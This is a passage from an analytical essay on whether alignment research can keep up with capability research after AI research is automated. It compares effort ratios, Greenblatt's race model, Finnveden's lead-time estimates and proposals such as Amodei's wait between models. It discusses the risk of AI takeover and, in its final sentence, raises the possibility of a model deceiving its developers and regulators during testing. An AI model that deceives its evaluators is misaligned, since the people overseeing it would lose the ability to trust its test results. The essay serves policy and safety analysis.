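|---|---|---|
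| 0.05 | 4.8% | 5% longer |
| 0.2 | 17% | 20% longer |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% longer |
| 1 | 50% | Twice as long |
| 10 | 91% | Eleven times as long |

L doesn't appear in the condition, so a million AI researchers would finish both jobs sooner than a thousand would, but the same job would still finish first. Only the ratio and the share determine which one. People often worry that automated AI research will leave no time for alignment, and the usual reply is that AI speeds up alignment research too. Under this condition, the two effects cancel out exactly.

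If alignment's share of the labour is too small, the shortfall accumulates. With a ratio of 0.1 and a 5% share, alignment covers a little over half of each capability step. After ten steps, it is nearly five steps behind.

Greenblatt's 5% doesn't include alignment work that pays for itself commercially. If the ratio is 0.2 and developers would do three-quarters of the alignment work anyway to satisfy customers, the safety budget has to cover only the remaining 0.05, and a 5% share is just enough.

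The condition also assumes that all the alignment work can start at once. If researchers have to study the finished successor to do the last quarter of it, alignment will finish later than capability, however large its share, and the company will have to wait before using the successor.

### Unequal returns to labour

In this simple version, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research in both fields. But if a shortage of compute holds back capability research more than alignment research, extra labour helps alignment more.

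Suppose that when both teams grow n-fold, capability research goes n^0.3 times as fast and alignment research n^0.7 times as fast. Nobody has measured these exponents, which are only for illustration. If A and C are still the amounts of labour each job would take at the original team sizes, the condition becomes

A ÷ C ≤ (s ÷ (1 − s)) × n^0.4

A hundredfold rise in labour makes capability research about 4 times as fast and alignment research about 25 times as fast. The highest ratio that a 5% share can handle therefore rises from 0.053 to about 0.33. A 5% share can now handle a ratio of 0.2, which was nearly four times too high before.

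In Redwood Research's essay on handing over to AI, Greenblatt writes that extra thinking work, relative to extra compute, probably helps alignment more than it helps capability. He hopes alignment will therefore take a smaller share of the effort as AI labour becomes plentiful.

If the exponents are the other way round, the same hundredfold rise in labour lowers the limit from 0.053 to about 0.008. The exponents could be that way round if alignment researchers can't build on each other's work, as Soares fears, or if they produce results faster than anyone can check them. A company would then fall further behind on alignment as it added AI researchers, even if it kept the share constant.

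Even favourable exponents help little if the problem is very hard. Labour would have to grow about 1,600-fold for a 5% share to handle a ratio of 1, and about 500,000-fold for a ratio of 10.

### The 95/5 split

Rogero argues that a company that spends 95% of its effort on capability and 5% on alignment will end up with a powerful misaligned AI even if the two are equally hard. If labour has equal returns in both fields, he is right by a wide margin, because with this split and a ratio of 1, alignment takes nineteen times as long as capability. If the capability step takes six months, the alignment work takes nine and a half years.

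Rogero also considers the reply that compute limits capability work more than alignment work. He answers that this difference would have to be at least several orders of magnitude to make up for both the lopsided split and the greater difficulty of alignment. But if the two were equally difficult, a nineteenfold difference, a little over one order of magnitude, would be enough. It would have to reach a thousandfold only if alignment took more than about fifty times as much work as capability. His answer therefore relies on his separate belief that alignment is much harder, and it is weaker against someone who doubts that.

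"Equally hard" could also refer to the two problems as a whole, in which case the steps after handoff could still differ in difficulty. Suppose each problem takes 10,000 researcher-years, with all the capability work coming after handoff but 9,600 researcher-years of the alignment work coming before it. That leaves 400 researcher-years of alignment work after handoff, so the ratio of alignment to capability work is 0.04, and a 5% share of the labour is enough for alignment. But someone has to do the first 9,600 researcher-years of alignment work, and Rogero doesn't think anyone will.

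### Greenblatt's race

Greenblatt tested the 5% share with a rough model of what happens after handoff. In the model, as in his estimate of the labour alignment needs, more than 100,000 agents have to do the equivalent of 20 serial years of research before capability rises by three standard deviations. He assumes the company never slows down for long and always spends 95% of its resources on capability.

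He guesses that the first system thinks about 40 times as fast as a person, and that 5% of the company's AI researchers would be more than 100,000 agents. At that speed, 20 years of research takes half a year. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 65% chance that capability makes the whole advance in less time than that, so at first sight alignment will probably fall behind.

But the AI researchers also improve as capability rises. Greenblatt treats systems one standard deviation above the first as equivalent to researchers working three times as fast, and systems two standard deviations above it as equivalent to researchers working ten times as fast. He calculates that if capability rises steadily, alignment stays ahead as long as the rise takes more than about 0.05 years, or 18 days. He puts the chance that things turn out fine at about 80%.

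The 18 days look too short. If the agents work at 40 times human speed for the first third of the climb, 120 times for the second and 400 times for the last, they average about 187 times human speed and need about 39 days to do 20 years of research.

| Part of a 39-day climb | Speed compared with people | Research done |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 days | 40 times | 1.4 years |
| Next 13 days | 120 times | 4.3 years |
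| Last 13 days | 400 times | 14.3 years |

Greenblatt's figure is about right if the speed rises smoothly and keeps rising. If the final systems count as 30 times as fast as the first, the average is about 340 times human speed, so 20 years of research takes 21 days. Greenblatt didn't say how he got 0.05, and he described the modelling as crude.

Moving the threshold from 18 to 39 days could lower his estimated chance of success from 80% to about 65%. This assumes that he gives a 20% chance to climbs shorter than 18 days and a 65% chance to climbs shorter than half a year, with the probability in between spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

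A larger problem is that, in the 39-day version, systems at least two standard deviations above the first do more than 70% of the research. Somebody has to align those systems before anyone can trust their work, and when they first appear, the agents have done less than six of the 20 years of work. Greenblatt acknowledges that in practice alignment and capability would both improve continuously. Doing 20 years of work by the end is therefore not enough unless alignment also keeps up along the way.

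By the time 100,000 alignment agents have done 2 million agent-years of research, the other 95% of the agents have done 38 million agent-years of capability work. If the whole climb in capability takes less work than that, it will finish before the alignment research does. So Greenblatt is betting that the effort ratio for the climb, alignment work divided by capability work, is below 0.053.

His 80% is also conditional on developers having already aligned the first system. Combining it with his odds for that stage gives about a 60% chance of getting through both stages if the company spends its 5% well, and about 24% on his default odds. He later thought part of those default odds was too pessimistic.

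Experts disagree about how long such a climb would take. Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI improving itself would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If so, the climb would probably take much longer than half a year, and Greenblatt's agents would have plenty of time. Christiano expects much faster progress. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of working at that level. He hopes AI systems will find the solution during the explosion itself, which is the race Greenblatt's model describes.

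### When slow progress goes with hard alignment

Greenblatt requires 20 years of research however long it takes for capability to increase. But if Lifland is right that returns to labour are similar in alignment and capability research, alignment tends to be harder when capability progress is slower.

An invented example shows how this affects the odds. A slow climb leaves time for 100 years of alignment research and a fast one for 10, and both are equally likely. Alignment is also equally likely to be easy or hard. It needs 4 years of research if easy and 40 if hard in the first row, and 25 or 250 in the second.

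| Research needed | Chance of success if unrelated | If slow progress goes with hard alignment | If fast progress goes with hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 40 years | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 25 or 250 years | 25% | 0% | 50% |

In the first row, alignment fails only when a fast climb coincides with hard alignment. In the second, it succeeds only when a slow climb coincides with easy alignment. The correlation Lifland expects makes both combinations rarer, so it pushes the odds of success towards 100% in the first row and towards 0% in the second. It should therefore make Greenblatt, who starts at 80%, more optimistic, and someone who starts at 20% more pessimistic.

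The last column fits a world in which intelligence has a small, simple core, and there the odds move towards the middle.

### Lead time as a price

In his essay on handing over to AI, Greenblatt calls a version of the effort ratio the "deference-goodness tax". It is the effort needed to keep systems of a given capability inside the basin of good deference, divided by the effort needed to reach that capability. He measures both in compute, including the compute used to run the AI researchers and their experiments. The numerator includes work on judgement and strategic wisdom as well as on alignment in the narrow sense.

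The alignment tax could be close to zero if people find methods before handoff that keep working afterwards, or it could be tenfold. A company can reduce the tax by accepting more risk.

Greenblatt also expresses the total tax as lead time, meaning how far ahead of outside dangers, such as a less careful rival, the AI systems need to be at handoff. He adds up the tax from the weakest system that would be safe to hand off to, up to the point where AI can easily stabilise the situation or progress from software alone runs out. The total might be three months, for example.

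A company that needs three months of lead but has only one may still succeed. Its AI systems could gain time by negotiating with rivals or arguing for new laws, or could make rivals less dangerous by giving them better alignment methods. The systems don't need all three months at the start, as long as they keep gaining time as fast as they use it.

Greenblatt thinks that if developers do a good job on the first system, the AI systems have perhaps more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. This is higher than the 80% in his race, but the AI systems are also better placed, because they can choose when to advance capability and when to stop and work on alignment.

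At 40 times human speed, an agent can do 3.3 years of serial research in a month. If all 2 million agents implied by his race spent that month on alignment, they would do about 6.7 million agent-years of work, more than three times the amount he wants, but they would have only a sixth of the 20 serial years. A month is enough only if parallel work can make up for some of the missing serial time, if faster successors supply the rest, or if alignment needs less than he guessed in the race.

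The company could also waste the lead. Greenblatt warns that its leaders might ignore advice from their AI systems to slow down, or order those systems to go as fast as possible. He imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance with no risk of takeover.

### How much research a month of lead buys

Lukas Finnveden, the Open Philanthropy employee who equated 100 tokens with one second of a human researcher's work, also estimated in 2023 how much alignment research a coalition could do with a lead over its rivals. In his simplified plan, a cautious coalition keeps its lead by moving as fast as its rivals until going further would create a significant risk of AI takeover. It then stops all capability research and works only on alignment until its rivals catch up.

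Finnveden imagined a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time. The same chips could then run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens a second. Each copy writes about 50 tokens a second, and he split the 100 tokens between ten copies working side by side.

Ten copies then count as one AI researcher. Together they use 500 tokens a second and work five times as fast as a person. Working around the clock triples their output, so they do 15 months of human work in a month. Dividing 20 million tokens a second by 500 gives 40,000 such researchers.

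Finnveden gives 15,000, apparently because he counted the longer working day in each researcher's speed but not in the total amount of work. His unrounded figure of 23 million tokens a second gives 230,000 researcher-seconds of work every second. Dividing that by 15 gives about 15,000, but the 15 includes the longer day and the 230,000 doesn't. Dividing by 5, which leaves out the longer day, gives 46,000.

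On the corrected figures, each month of lead provides about 50,000 researcher-years, compared with about 19,000 on his. Greenblatt's 2 million agent-years would take 40 months of lead. But Finnveden also considers a model trained with a thousand times as much compute in four months instead of twelve, which would leave enough chips to run 100 times as many copies. A month of lead would then provide 5 million researcher-years, and the coalition would need only 12 days to reach 2 million.

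The extra chips don't shorten the serial time. At 15 months of work per calendar month, 20 years of serial work use up 16 months of the lead, however many copies the coalition runs.

Finnveden points out that a coalition loses its whole lead at once if someone steals its models, and will then mainly have helped less careful developers build superintelligence sooner. Christiano has a similar worry about China, and thinks AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

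The United States currently leads China by about six to seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026). The lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't copy methods and learn from American models. The article concludes that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people think, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. This effect doesn't help a company whose nearest rival is also American.

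### Would companies pay?

Suppose a company has a three-month lead over a rival that has the same resources and does no alignment work. If the effort ratio is 0.05, the leader can keep alignment level with capability through five years of capability work before the rival catches up. At a ratio of 0.5, it can do so through six months of capability work, and at 10, through about nine days. So competition matters little if alignment takes little work, but if it takes a lot, even a company that wants to do it can't keep it up for long without a slowdown that also binds its rivals.

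A company could also fail to do alignment work that takes little effort. Michael Dickens argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that a developer might know how to align superintelligence and still skip the work for fear that a competitor would get there first. Elsewhere he points out that AI companies already employ many researchers of human-level intelligence and assign most of them to capabilities work. He sees little reason to expect them to treat human-level AI researchers differently. The leading company will still have a rival a few months behind and can still say it has to stay competitive.

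One counterargument is that companies may become more careful, because the danger will be more obvious by then. Another is that they may not have to change anything, because a constant share of AI labour provides more alignment labour as AI improves. But capability research gets more labour too, so this works only if alignment's share is large enough to meet the required ratio of alignment work to capability work, or if alignment benefits more from added labour than capability does.

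In July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research compute to safety. If compute were a good measure of effort, that split would keep up with a ratio of at most 0.064. The company has since moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of capability research, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). These moves are large compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted there. But as AI systems take over more of the research, how the company divides their labour matters more than how it divides its human staff.

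Companies have sometimes accepted delays for safety. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which reports this, also notes that Anthropic has warned investors that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors.

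These delays are a sacrifice for the companies, but neither one commits them to provide whatever alignment turns out to need. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, Rodriguez reports. If competing companies all have such rules, the least careful one can lower the standard for the others.

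*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's proposals, quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments give companies incentives to change their research priorities if automated AI research passes a threshold at which it is likely to pose severe risks. Companies would be encouraged to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The resources moved to safety work would directly raise alignment's share.

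### A wait between models

Amodei has also proposed slowing down the chain of successors. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies also had to slow capability so that prevention could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Diario TI reports that the company could use the model for safety work in the meantime.

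The wait adds time in which the new model can work on alignment but not on capability. The table below gives the highest effort ratio at which alignment still keeps up. It assumes equal returns to labour, a capability step that takes 90 days, a normal alignment share of 5% and no capability progress during the wait.

| Length of wait | Alignment keeps its 5% during the wait | Alignment gets all the AI researchers during the wait |
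|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 14 days | 0.061 | 0.22 |
| 60 days | 0.088 | 0.75 |
| 90 days | 0.11 | 1.1 |

How the company uses the new model during the wait makes a tenfold difference to the ratio of alignment work to capability work it can handle. If the idle researchers serve customers, a 90-day wait only doubles that ratio. If they all work on alignment, the company can keep up even when alignment is as much work as capability, so the wait would resolve Rogero's objection to the 95/5 split, at least when the two are equally difficult. Amodei's proposal allows this but doesn't require it.

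The wait also becomes more valuable as AI speeds up. If a capability step takes nine days instead of 90, a 90-day wait raises the limit elevenfold, to about 0.58, even if alignment's share stays at 5%. In Greenblatt's race, the first system can do 6.6 serial years of research during a 60-day wait, and its successor, which is three times as fast, can do nearly 20 during another. Together that is more than the 20 years he asks for before anyone has built a system two standard deviations above the first. Two 14-day waits would allow about six years.

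But older models could continue capability research during the wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly more capable".

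Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company continues it throughout the period of rapid progress. The company has also postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this causes a median delay of only two or three days, although he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the postponement.

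Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait for each generation of models would delay the point of no return by 84 days, if it is six generations away and nothing else advances during the waits. He considers this hopelessly inadequate, and criticises Amodei for being willing to adopt the longer wait only if competitors do the same. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

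Amodei has said that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By Lifland's estimates, the proposed wait would provide less than half a year. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes aligned AI systems can stay ahead of misaligned ones. According to *Being Against Handoverism*, he thinks this will fail on the current path, and that even a better path would require a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set.

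A wait of fixed length can be too short if alignment turns out to be harder than expected. Amodei also wants an agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. In principle, that would keep alignment level with capability however much more work alignment took, because the company would have to wait until it was done. But the agency would have to know when it was done, and a model that can fool its developers in tests might fool the agency too.
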